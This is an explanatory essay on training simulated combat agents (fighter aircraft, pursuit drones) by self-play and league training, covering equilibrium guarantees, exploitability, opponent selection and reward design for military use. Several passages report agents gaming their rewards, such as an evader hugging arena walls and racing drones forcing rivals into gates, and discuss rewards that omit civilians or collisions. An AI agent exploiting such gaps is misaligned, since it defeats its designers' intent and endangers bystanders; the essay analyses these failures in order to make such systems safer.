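# Training combat AI by competition in simulated warfare, and whether the result is safe

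## Combat agents trained by competition, and three meanings of "safe"

Competitive training produces combat software without anyone writing down its tactics. Developers put two programs into a simulated battle, score the outcome, adjust the programs to make whatever raised the score more likely, and repeat the battle, often millions of times. Defence contractors and research laboratories have used the method on simulated fighter aircraft, drones that chase other drones, and the computer-controlled enemies that pilots meet in training simulators. Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a program faces the question of whether it has learned anything besides how to win.

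### One simulated dogfight

The AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA in 2019 and 2020, are an unusually well-documented example. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the arena their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built for the competition. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), written by the team behind Lockheed Martin's entry, describes the rules of the fight.

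Two identical simulated F-16s fight with guns only. Each program receives its own aircraft's position, speed, attitude, fuel and remaining "health", and much the same information about its opponent, all without sensor error. It sets the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle fifty times per simulated second. The simulation calculates damage from the aircraft's positions and headings instead of tracking shells. An aircraft damages its opponent whenever the opponent is inside a cone two degrees wide that extends from the attacker's nose, at a range *d* of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second is (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, which falls from one unit at 500 feet to zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft loses when its health reaches zero or it drops below 1,000 feet. If neither has lost after 300 seconds, the fight is a draw.

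The program is an *agent*, software that observes a situation and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the learned rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, here a neural network that turns flight data into control settings. (Lockheed's agent had three such policies for flying, plus a fourth that chose among them ten times a second.) The *reward* is the numerical score that training maximises. *Reinforcement learning* does this by trial and error, making actions that lead to a higher score more likely. Early in training, an agent almost never points its aircraft's nose within a degree of a moving target, so Lockheed's team also rewarded it for intermediate achievements such as getting behind its opponent.

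The agent also needs opponents to train against. In *self-play*, these are present or past copies of itself. The Johns Hopkins team trained its newest agent against a store of frozen older ones. Whenever the newest agent won often enough, the team added a copy of it to the store and continued training. Lockheed's team combined self-play with thirty other opponents and trained each flying policy for up to a month. The finished agent won all five of its bouts against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

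### What a perfect player would look like

Game theory supplies a standard for judging such an agent that doesn't depend on who happened to enter the tournament. A *zero-sum game* is a contest in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Write u(a, b) for the average score of the first side when it flies policy a and its enemy flies policy b; the enemy then scores −u(a, b). A pair of policies A and B is a *Nash equilibrium* if, for every alternative a and b,

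u(a, B) ≤ u(A, B) ≤ u(A, b).

The left half means that the first side can't do better by abandoning A while its enemy sticks to B. The right half should matter more to a military buyer, because it means that the first side averages at least u(A, B) whatever policy b the enemy uses. In a fair fight between identical aircraft, that value is zero, so even an enemy that has studied A for years can't do better than break even on average. *Exploitability* measures how far a real policy falls short of this guarantee, by comparing what the best possible opponent could gain against it with the value of perfect play.

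An equilibrium policy often has to randomise, just as a poker player must sometimes bluff. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, and *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) uses this result to argue that equilibrium is a reasonable goal for self-play.

Some air-combat research fits the definition exactly. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) gives an agent 100 points for shooting down its enemy and makes the two sides' rewards sum to zero. The AlphaDogfight simulator's own reward, however, counted damage dealt, so two aircraft that pointed their guns at each other head-on would both have scored. The mathematical guarantees are weaker for such *general-sum* games, where both sides can gain or both can lose.

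### The argument for competition

When an agent in self-play has a weakness, its opponent earns reward for finding it, and the agent's next version earns reward for fixing it. If this process ever settles, it should settle on a policy with no weaknesses left for an opponent to find.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess and Go, where players take turns and see the full state of the game. Dogfighters move simultaneously, which makes their problem harder. However, *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) lists several proofs that particular learning algorithms also reach equilibrium in games with simultaneous moves when both sides observe the true state.

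The practical results are good too. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of three simulated drones to catch a fourth. One team practised against a single evader that followed fixed rules. It caught that evader in 65% of trials but caught an evader trained by self-play in only 3.5%, and most of the other trials ended with a pursuer crashing. A second team, which had trained against a growing pool of past evaders, caught the self-play evader 88% of the time. This comparison favours the second team, since it had practised against earlier versions of the same evader. But the gap was almost as wide against an evader from a separate training run that neither team had met, which the second team caught 93% of the time and the first team 23%.

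The absence of a theorem doesn't always matter, either. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained by plain self-play for Generals.io, a strategy game in which players can't see the whole board. The agent was rewarded only for the final win or loss. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

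Self-play also produces tactics that no instructor would have suggested. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalls that the Go program AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner openings that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Such unexpected tactics are a large part of the attraction for an air force, and also part of the worry.

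### The argument against it

Training by competition may never settle. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* warns that with hidden information, or in general-sum games, self-play can cycle and leave policies that are easy to exploit. *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different failure in one-on-one drone pursuit. Under the simplest form of self-play, the pursuer ended up with the evader in view more than 90% of the time in every training run. The team interpreted this as a collapse of the evader, which had stopped finding useful defences, rather than an equilibrium.

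An agent's progress against its own earlier versions is a poor guide to how it will fare against other opponents. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated fighter agent beat its previous version in 64% of dogfights and lost 15%. This shows improvement against only one opponent, and superhuman Go programs have lost to agents trained solely to beat them. A more direct test is to train an opponent against the finished policy and measure how much it gains. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later work that shares the overview's main title, did this for six training methods on six two-player video games. Against the best method, Nash-DQN, the trained opponent gained zero or less in five of the six games; plain self-play did worse. Low exploitability therefore seems attainable, at least in small games, but practising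 against an opponent doesn't guarantee it.

Better algorithms may well fix much of this, but they don't address the second objection, which is that the simulator defines u(a, b). I would call that objection decisive if competition were the only safeguard available.

An agent can play the exact equilibrium of a simulated game that misrepresents real combat. The guarantee covers only the enemy policies b that are possible in the simulation, so it doesn't extend to an enemy with an aircraft or jammer that the simulation lacks. Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, find that studies frequently give both sides the same aircraft and simplify the radar. The agent also loses no points for breaking a limit that the score omits.

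Dharna and colleagues collect 26 first-hand cases of software behaving in surprising ways. In many of them, the software satisfied its stated objective without doing what its designers intended. Gavin and Bronz saw a mild version of this when their evader learned to stay close to the arena walls, because the pursuers avoided flying out of bounds. The researchers then penalized the evader for being near the walls. They also gave neither side any reward when the other crashed, so that the drones would learn to chase and dodge instead of forcing each other into the ground.

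A defender of competitive training can fairly reply that the remedy is to find the missing limit and add it to the score, but this works only for limits that somebody thinks of.

### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call a combat agent safe may mean any of three things.

- **Dependability**: it works as tested when conditions change.
- **Resistance to exploitation**: it holds up against an enemy who studies it and looks for a weakness.
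- **Restraint**: it respects limits that the reward may omit, such as a border, a ceasefire or the presence of civilians.

An interceptor drone guarding an airbase might be dependable, performing as well in rain and at night as it did in trials. But an enemy could recover a crashed one, train an opponent against its software, and find a weaving path that reliably makes it fly into the ground. Even if the manufacturer fixes that weakness, the drone may still chase an intruder low over a crowded road, because the training arena had no people in it.

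The same distinctions appear in real agents. Lockheed's dogfighting agent had a dependability problem during development that was unrelated to any enemy. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks, given identical inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different models of graphics processor. These differences compounded fifty times a second and were sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The team responded by cutting off the surplus decimal places in training.

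*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) bears on both dependability and restraint. With DARPA funding, the researchers trained racing drones in simulation and then flew real ones. Drones trained against a rival kept closer to their simulated speed than drones trained alone (a gap of 0.43 metres per second against 0.76) and crashed less. The two groups also had different rewards, so competition may not fully explain the improvement. Yet in three real races against an unfamiliar and rather bad opponent, the competitively trained drone crashed every time, twice while clearly ahead. The opponent flew in ways that training had not included, although nobody had designed it to beat the drone.

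The same drones also learned to block. In one real race, the leader swung wide at a gate and forced its rival into the frame. The reward did nothing to discourage this. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead and lost 2 for its own fatal crash, but lost nothing when another drone crashed. Such blocking may be acceptable in a race, but it would not be in airspace shared with friendly aircraft.

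The three properties can also conflict, because an enemy can exploit a limit that an agent reliably respects. After Gavin and Bronz penalised their evader for approaching the boundary, the pursuers learned to herd it towards that boundary and wait for it to turn back.

Competition bears most directly on resistance to exploitation, which is the subject of the equilibrium argument. Competition may also make an agent more dependable by exposing it to more varied situations. The equilibrium argument gives no reason to expect restraint, except where crossing a limit also loses the fight, as flying below 1,000 feet did under the AlphaDogfight rules.

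### Where such training is in use

As of late 2026 the published work is mostly research, with air combat having the largest share. Pierron and Lahire tabulate 22 studies and list self-play as a main technique in eight of them. They also mention the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, a plan to field more than a thousand autonomous drones alongside crewed fighters, but link it to this research only through related principles of cooperation. This link is not evidence that those aircraft fly policies trained by self-play.

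Work on drone pursuit has moved further beyond simulation. Tang and colleagues flew their policies on real quadrotors without retraining them, though an external motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions. Another group, Gavin and Bronz, includes a researcher affiliated with the defence company Thales (Gavin) and has so far tested only in simulation.

The third use is as a simulated opponent. In *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) of Norway's defence research establishment write that current computer-generated enemies are so predictable that instructors have to control much of their behaviour by hand. They consider learned opponents useful for pilot training, mission planning and developing tactics. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) connect fighter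 agents trained partly by self-play to VR-Forces, a simulation tool used by defence organisations, so that people can fly with or against them. An unrestrained agent can't shoot down a real aircraft in a simulation, but it can teach pilots to expect behaviour that real enemies don't show.

Language models in wargames are a separate case. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns first from huge quantities of text and then from further training on skills such as mathematics and coding. When researchers give one a briefing and ask it to command a side in a crisis, winning or losing does not by itself change the model, so its choices reflect what it learned elsewhere. Whether it escalates or holds back is therefore not evidence about whether competitive training causes escalation. Some researchers do now train language models by self-play, and a model that learned to command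 by winning wargames would belong in the same category as the dogfighting agents, because the distinction depends on how a model was trained rather than what kind of program it is.

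## Choosing the opponents an agent trains against

Gavin and Bronz compared two teams of net-carrying drones trained with the same simulator and learning algorithm. The teams differed only in the opponents they had practised against. An agent earns no reward for countering a manoeuvre that none of its opponents tries, so whoever picks the opponents largely decides what the agent learns.

Developers usually train an agent against the latest copy of itself, a random past copy, or a past copy picked because it still beats the agent. The fourth and most elaborate option is a *league*, a pool of varied opponents that includes specialists trained to find the agent's weaknesses.

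### Going round in circles

An agent that trains only against its latest copy can cycle through the same strategies, a well-known problem that DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which describes an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, explains with rock-paper-scissors. If the agent currently favours rock, its next version learns to play paper, the version after that learns scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so a chart of wins against the previous version would show steady progress even though the agent had not improved overall.

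*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) measured exploitability, here the sum of what a perfect opponent could gain against each of the two players. If a win is worth one point, two players who each always show the same move score 2, the worst possible score. Plain self-play scored 1.999 after 5,000 steps, while a method called fictitious play scored 0.025.

*Fictitious self-play*, the version of that method for learning agents, draws each opponent from all past copies with equal probability. If the pool starts with one rock player, the best reply is paper until paper players outnumber rock players by more than two to one. Then scissors does better, and later rock does. The best reply keeps changing, but each new copy is a smaller fraction of the pool, so the mix shifts less and less and settles at a third of each move. Against that mix, no move does better than break even on average.

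The mathematical guarantee applies to the mix, so the newest copy may still always play scissors. Savcı notes that developers of modern agents generally keep the last network rather than an average of all of them. A developer who wants the guarantee would have to deploy the whole pool and draw a policy from it at random before each fight. The alternative is a training method whose latest policy converges. GARIP is one attempt at this, and it pulls the policy towards a running average of its own past.

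### Spending practice where the agent still loses

An even mix is also wasteful. As Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, points out, it can spend a large number of games on opponents that are much weaker than the agent and teach it little. The usual remedy is *prioritised fictitious self-play*, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced for AlphaStar. Write w(B) for the agent's win rate against a past opponent B. The chance of drawing B for the next game is

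P(B) = (1 − w(B))^p / Σ (1 − w(C))^p,

where the sum runs over every opponent C in the pool and the developer chooses the power p. The table works this out for a pool of three opponents with p = 2. Its last column uses a different weight, w(1 − w), for comparison.

| Agent's win rate | Weight (1 − w)² | Share of games | Share if the weight is w(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 18% |
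| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 32% |

With p = 1 the shares would be about 7%, 36% and 57%, and a higher p concentrates practice further on the hardest opponent. The agent stops training against any opponent it always beats. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an even mix trains for a good average result, whereas this rule comes closer to training for the best worst-case result. A military buyer should care about the worst case rather than the average, since an enemy will use whichever tactic works.

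The rule can also fail. An agent that loses to a much stronger opponent whatever it tries learns very little, so Vinyals and colleagues switched struggling agents to the w(1 − w) weight, which favours even matches. Win rates also go out of date. An agent can lose a skill it has stopped practising, and this goes undetected if the opponent that would expose it has a weight of zero and is never selected, so AlphaStar kept re-estimating the win rates throughout training.

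Because aircraft can crash on their own, Gavin and Bronz replaced win rate with a score that gives the pursuers 1 if the evader crashes and 0 if a pursuer crashes or the evader gets away. A catch scores between 0 and 1, with more for a quicker one. An evader that keeps flying into the ground therefore gets almost no weight as a training partner, which is sensible because chasing it teaches the pursuers nothing.

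### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents for it at once, over 44 days. Three were *main agents*, one for each playable race, and these were the agents the team wanted to produce. The main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against prioritised opponents from the whole pool. The remaining 15% were against past copies they could no longer beat and old exploiters.

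The other nine agents existed only to improve the three main agents. Three *main exploiters* trained only against the main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, the system froze a copy of it into the pool and reset the exploiter to its starting point so that it would find something new. Six *league exploiters* trained against the whole pool to find strategies that none of its members could handle. By the end, the pool held almost 900 frozen players.

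An exploiter only needs to beat the main agent, so it may rely on one trick that any other competent player would defeat. The main agent then plays a frozen copy of the exploiter repeatedly until it learns to counter the trick. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who practise with a player to expose that player's flaws.

The team also ran smaller experiments, on one map and with one match-up, to see what each component contributed. The table gives each agent's Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses, and its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

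| Training opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against own past |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy | 1,519 | 46% |
| Even mix of past copies | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised mix | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest copy, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

The agent that trained only against its latest copy was nearly the strongest of the four, yet it lost more often than it won against some earlier version of itself. Researchers call this *forgetting*. The even mix largely prevented it, but the agent's rating was almost 400 points lower after the same amount of training. Combining the latest copy with prioritised old ones gave the best figure in both columns, and many later projects, including Gavin and Bronz's, split their games the same way.

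Adding main exploiters to that combination raised the main agent's Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. These gains may be somewhat overstated because the opponents in the rating test included early exploiters from the full league, a kind of opponent already familiar to agents that had trained with exploiters.

The full league produced an agent that ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Its main exploiters also did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. But each exploiter played a limited number of games before its reset, while an enemy with a captured copy could play as many as it wanted. The human players had even less chance to find weaknesses, because they met AlphaStar under an anonymous account. Vinyals and colleagues say that these matches did not directly measure whether someone could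 exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

This training takes a lot of computation. Each of the twelve agents used 32 of Google's specialised AI processors for the full 44 days, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names the extra computation as the main drawback of having three types of agent. Gavin and Bronz, who used a prioritised pool without exploiters, finished in five and a half hours on one desktop computer. Later researchers have instead kept the exploiters and tried to make them more effective. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a specific goal, and reports that this makes them much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's were.

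### The Coliseum, and what an Elo rating measures

The Johns Hopkins team trained its dogfighters against frozen older copies of themselves in a system called the Coliseum, which is simpler than AlphaStar's league. DeMay and colleagues trace the Coliseum to an internal project that began in 2018.

When the newest agent reaches the win ratio needed to enter the store, the Coliseum also moves training one step along a *curriculum*, a series of scenarios that starts with an easier task and ends with the full fight. Like Lockheed's intermediate rewards, the curriculum addresses the problem that a beginner rarely scores in a full dogfight. Its designers have to make sure that skills learned in the easy scenarios carry over to the hard ones.

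The Coliseum measures agents' skill with Elo ratings and chooses stronger agents as opponents more often. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other. After enough games, the ratings settle at the values that best fit the results.

A rating system that gives each player a single number, such as Elo, can't represent a cycle. If three agents always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, each beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three end up with the same rating. Elo then predicts an even contest for every pairing, although the result of each is certain.

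Ratings are a worse guide to choosing opponents when the pool is uneven. Suppose a pool holds nine agents that always play rock and one that always plays scissors, and the newest agent always plays paper. The newest agent beats nine of its ten opponents and gets the top rating. The scissors player loses to all nine rock players and gets the bottom rating, yet it beats the top-rated agent every time. A developer who draws opponents by rating would seldom pick the scissors player. The prioritised rule uses the newest agent's own results against each opponent, so it would always pick the scissors player.

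The more dogfighting tactics form cycles, the more this matters for the Coliseum, though DeMay and colleagues say that users can change the selection rule. Some leagues go further and discard low-rated members. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains against a league of fixed size, in which a new copy of the agent replaces the lowest-rated member if the copy's rating is higher. That rule would remove the scissors player. The agent also trains against a separate store of its past copies and a set of deliberately flawed hand-written players, which should make up for some of the loss.

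Ratings have no natural zero, so Vinyals and colleagues set theirs by giving the game's built-in "elite" bot a rating of 0. A rise of 300 points during training means that the agent does better against the pool than it used to. An enemy outside the pool has no rating, and the agent's own rating can't be used to predict how it would do against that enemy unless the enemy resembles agents in the pool.

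*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested training methods on a Street Fighter match-up and found that ratings under plain self-play levelled off and began to oscillate, while those under fictitious self-play and league training kept climbing. This is evidence for using larger pools of opponents, but the ratings were measured within the training populations, which limits how much can be read into the rising curves.

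*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) shows that a training method can produce agents that win more matches but are easier to exploit. The researchers trained agents for a simplified fighting game with four methods, running each method five times, and then trained new opponents against every finished agent. One method, EMAgnet, beat both versions of plain self-play head to head, yet the new opponents did best against EMAgnet's agents. Prioritised self-play beat every other method, but its agents were about as exploitable as those from plain self-play, with no statistically significant difference. The researchers tuned each method only lightly, so the ranking could change. The mismatch between the two measures is more important than the ranking, because a tournament alone would not have revealed it.

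### Drones and board games

Gavin and Bronz also trained a third team of pursuers against only the latest version of its evader. Over 10,000 simulated chases per pairing, this team caught the evader from its own training run 51% of the time, while the prioritised team caught that same evader 93% of the time. The third team caught the evader from prioritised training, which was harder to catch, only 22.5% of the time. These results show that old opponents are worth keeping, but not that weighting them is better than drawing them evenly, since Gavin and Bronz didn't test an even mix.

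In one-on-one drone pursuit, Tang and colleagues tested their trained agents against hand-scripted opponents that weren't in the self-play pool. They measured how much of the time the pursuer kept the evader in view. Pursuers trained against the latest copy kept the scripted evader in view 42% of the time, compared with 81% for those trained against an even mix and 88% for those trained against a prioritised mix. Among evaders, those trained against the even mix did best. The scripted pursuer kept them in view only 5% of the time, compared with 30% for the prioritised mix and 50% for the latest copy.

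The latest-copy evader had done much better a third of the way through training, when the scripted pursuer had it in view 6% of the time. It later lost most of a skill it had already learned. The prioritised evader also got worse, with its time in view rising from 7% early on to 30% at the end. Tang and colleagues suggest that agents which concentrate on sophisticated opponents become a little more vulnerable to simple ones. If so, a developer should keep some simple opponents in training, however easily the agent beats them.

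However, the paper describes the 81% as the evader's achievement, when a high figure is bad for an evader. It also gives two opposite accounts of the prioritised rule. In one, the pursuer mostly meets evaders it already beats, and in the other it mostly meets evaders that beat it. This doesn't affect the comparison between the latest copy and the even mix, but the prioritised results are hard to interpret without knowing which rule the team ran.

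Savcı's board-game experiments are tidier, and they suggest that a bigger pool of opponents isn't always better. Savcı ran each of several training methods eight times, then trained a new opponent against each finished agent. The table gives the new opponent's win rate, so a lower figure means the agent is harder to exploit.

| Game | Plain self-play | Fictitious self-play | GARIP |
|---|---|---|---|
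| Connect Four | 79% | 86% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 86% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 58% | 43% |
| Hex | 93% | 96% | 92% |

Plain self-play did best in Animal Shogi, a miniature relative of Japanese chess played on a board of three squares by four. It also beat GARIP in direct play, by 59% to 40%. Savcı's explanation is that self-play doesn't cycle in this game, so the remedies for cycling only hinder the agent. The training record supports this, since the new opponent's win rate in Animal Shogi fell steadily from 52% to 28% as plain self-play went on, whereas in Connect Four it stayed above 80%. Hex was too hard for every method.

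Fictitious self-play did worse than plain self-play in two of the four games where it was supposed to help or at least do no harm. It also did slightly worse in Hex, though that difference may be too small to count. Practising against old copies is evidently not enough when the agent has a limited training budget and must play with its last network. Plain self-play was enough for the superhuman Generals.io agent. A developer who says it was enough for a combat agent may well be right, but should be able to show a falling curve like the one from Animal Shogi for the fight in question.

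### Opponents that no pool contains

Training against a varied pool of opponents can stop an agent from forgetting, cycling through the same strategies, or specialising against one opponent. But the pool contains only opponents that training has already produced, so no rule for weighting them can select a tactic that never arose in training.

The fighting game that McDonald and colleagues used has a special attack that can win a round outright. To perform it, a player must hold the attack button for a full second and then release it while pressing forward or back. An agent pressing buttons at random has about a 0.001% chance of doing this. Agents from all four methods almost never used the attack, apart from a brief period under one version of plain self-play. They therefore had almost no practice defending against it, a weakness that an opponent who knew the attack could have exploited.

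The same agents also had trouble with an opponent that did nothing. As they improved, they increasingly waited for the other side to move, and many of their games against a motionless player ran out of time. This is harmless in a fighting game, but an interceptor with the same habit might circle a loitering drone and never engage it.

AlphaStar's developers used human knowledge to help agents find tactics they might not discover on their own. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them badly, so trial and error steers it away from aircraft before it learns what they are good for. Vinyals and colleagues started every agent as an imitator of human players, using 971,000 recorded games, and kept steering agents towards human strategies afterwards, partly through rewards. In their smaller experiments, the agent had an Elo of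 1,540 with all of this help and 149 with none. Much of the league's variety came from those recordings, and an air force is unlikely to have a comparable archive of fights against the enemy it expects to fight.

Combat developers more often write extra opponents by hand. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), fighter agents progress through five levels. They face stationary targets, then aircraft that move and fire at random, then aircraft that follow combat rules, then an earlier learned policy, and finally a mix of policies from the previous levels. The Johns Hopkins team scripted an opponent that could brake sharply when an attacker closed in from behind, to make the attacker overshoot. Lockheed's thirty extra opponents served the same purpose, and Heron Systems, another entrant in the trials,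 built a league of 102 agents. A hand-written opponent can supply a tactic that self-play missed, as long as somebody on the team knows the tactic and the simulator can represent it.

A sensible check is to test agents against opponents kept out of training. Vinyals and colleagues prepared opponents that followed 17 hand-picked strategies, such as an early rush or an early switch to aircraft, and found that the main agents got better against them as league training continued. This is better evidence of general skill than any rating from inside the league, but the test covers only strategies that the team could think of, in a game whose rules both sides shared.

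Training against a larger pool of opponents also doesn't teach an agent restraint. An exploiter is rewarded when the main agent loses, so it gains nothing by luring that agent across a border or towards an airliner unless doing so also wins the fight.

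## Setting the score that training maximises

Exploiters and old copies push an agent to stop losing, but what counts as a loss depends on the reward. Developers have to choose how many points the agent gains for a kill, how many it loses for a crash, and whether it gains any just for getting behind the enemy. All these points count equally in training, so an agent that can collect more by circling behind its enemy than by shooting it down will tend to learn to circle.

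### What a combat reward contains

A typical combat reward combines a few large scores for how a fight ends with many small ones for how it is going. Greco (2026), in *ACE*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano on dogfights between simulated F-16s, gives the terms in detail. In one of the two rewards that Greco tested, each aircraft keeps its own score:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Hitting the enemy, or taking a hit | +30 or −30 |
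| Destroying the enemy, or being destroyed | +250 or −250 |
| Each step with the enemy in the agent's weapons zone | +4 |
| Each step in the enemy's weapons zone | −4 |
| Each step, for range, position and aim | −0.6 to +1 |
| Each metre closer to the enemy | +0.02 |
| Leaving the altitude band of 1,000 to 10,000 metres | −5,000 |
| Each step that passes | −0.08 |

Smaller penalties discourage flying upside down, drifting more than five kilometres from the enemy, and descending when already low. Near the altitude floor, the formula also cuts the points for fighting to as little as 5% of their normal value, so an aircraft about to hit the ground gains little by staying on its target.

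These weights amount to a military judgement, whether or not anyone intended one. The penalty for a crash equals twenty kill bonuses, so an agent that weighed only those two terms would pass up a guaranteed kill if the attempt carried more than a 5% risk of crashing.

Neither of Greco's rewards has a term for people on the ground, other aircraft in the area or an order to hold fire. A "crash" means leaving the altitude band, so a mid-air collision carries no penalty in itself. Such omissions are easy to make when the simulator contains only two aircraft. The AlphaDogfight agents, which broke rules that human pilots train under, had a similarly narrow score.

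### When extra points change the best strategy

The small scores in the table are *reward shaping*, intermediate points like those that Lockheed's team used to speed up learning. They can also change which strategy scores highest. Suppose a kill earns 10 points and the developer adds 5 each time the agent gets behind its enemy. An agent that kills the enemy on its first approach earns 15 points, while one that gets behind the enemy four times and breaks off each time without firing earns 20.

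Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" of this sort to the form of the extra reward, and identified a form that avoids them. The developer chooses a function Φ, called the *potential*, which gives every situation a number for how promising it is. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the extra reward

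F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

γ is the discount factor, a number at or just below 1 by which training multiplies a reward for each step of delay. For simplicity, this example sets γ to 1, and sets Φ to 5 when the agent is behind its enemy and 0 otherwise. Getting behind still earns 5 points, but losing the position now subtracts 5, so the four abandoned approaches earn nothing overall. A kill from behind earns 10 in total, because the agent loses the 5 points for its position when the fight ends.

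The same cancellation happens with any potential. Over a fight of T steps, each intermediate value of Φ enters the discounted total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

If the developer sets Φ to zero whenever a fight ends, only −Φ(s_0) remains. That term depends only on the starting position, so every strategy's total shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Without that reset, an agent would keep its 5 points when time ran out, giving it a reason to end the fight in a draw, sitting behind its enemy, instead of risking a shot.

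Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the problem, any extra reward outside this class may make a worse strategy score highest. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular simulator, but the developer can't assume that it is.

Greco's reward contains both kinds. The closing bonus adds 0.02 points for each metre gained and subtracts 0.02 for each metre lost. This equals the change in a potential of −0.02 times the distance, apart from discounting, a cap of 50 metres per step and the reduction near the ground. The 4 points per step for holding the enemy in the weapons zone don't come from a potential, because the agent keeps them when the enemy escapes.

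Developers can also withdraw the extra points before training ends. Lu and Chen (2025), in *Empowering Aerial Maneuver Games Through Model-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave a dogfighting agent hand-made bonuses for human-like flying while it practised against simple opponents. During self-play, each bonus was active only a quarter of the time. In the final stage, the score counted only damage and the aircraft's own health. Habits from the early stages may survive, but the agent no longer earns bonuses for them.

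### Shaping when the opponent is learning too

The 1999 theorem covers a single agent in a world whose rules stay fixed. An opponent that never changes can be treated as part of that world, but a self-play opponent can't, because it changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several learning agents and proved that potential-based shaping leaves the game's Nash equilibria unchanged. This holds because each player faces a single-agent problem when the other players' policies are held fixed, and the potential doesn't change which policies are best in that problem.

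The agents may still reach a different equilibrium than they would have without shaping. This can be an advantage. Devlin and Kudenko write in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that shaping can improve the policies a group of agents finally settles on, as well as the speed of learning.

Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has the same value, so the choice of equilibrium doesn't affect the guaranteed score. In a general-sum game, the choice can matter a great deal. For example, suppose two drones are flying straight at each other. Each would rather turn away than collide, but would prefer the other to turn. If one turns and the other flies on, neither gains by changing its action alone, so there are two equilibria, one for each drone that might turn. A potential that preserves both equilibria could still influence which drone learns to give way.

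### The price of a collision

Leaving an outcome out of the reward sets its price at zero, and that price can decide which tactic an agent learns. Suppose an agent can choose between two attacks with these invented results:

| Attack | Win | Loss | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Cautious | 55% | 43% | 2% |

If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a collision 0, the head-on attack averages 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 and the cautious one averages 0.55 − 0.43 = 0.12. Training will strongly favour the head-on attack.

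Now suppose a win scores 1 and a collision scores −c. The average score becomes 0.55 − 0.15c for the head-on attack and 0.12 − 0.02c for the cautious approach, so caution is better only when c is more than 0.43/0.13, or about 3.3. Counting a collision as an ordinary loss (c = 1) would be far too small a penalty. The head-on attack brings the agent's own aircraft home more often, in 70% of fights against 55%, so a penalty above 3.3 has to reflect something besides the value of that aircraft, such as wreckage falling on a town or a peacetime collision that starts a war. Training can't determine the penalty, because setting it requires a judgement about what the fight is for.

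The penalty can also be too high. Above c = 6, even the cautious attack averages less than zero, so if a draw scores 0, the agent does best by refusing to fight. In this example, only a penalty between about 3.3 and 6 produces a cautious fighter, and nobody would know those limits before training.

A collision also destroys the enemy's aircraft. If each side loses c points for it, their scores add up to −2c, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the equilibrium guarantee for such games doesn't apply. The developer could make the game zero-sum again by awarding the enemy c points whenever the agent loses them, but the simulated enemy would then earn points for ramming.

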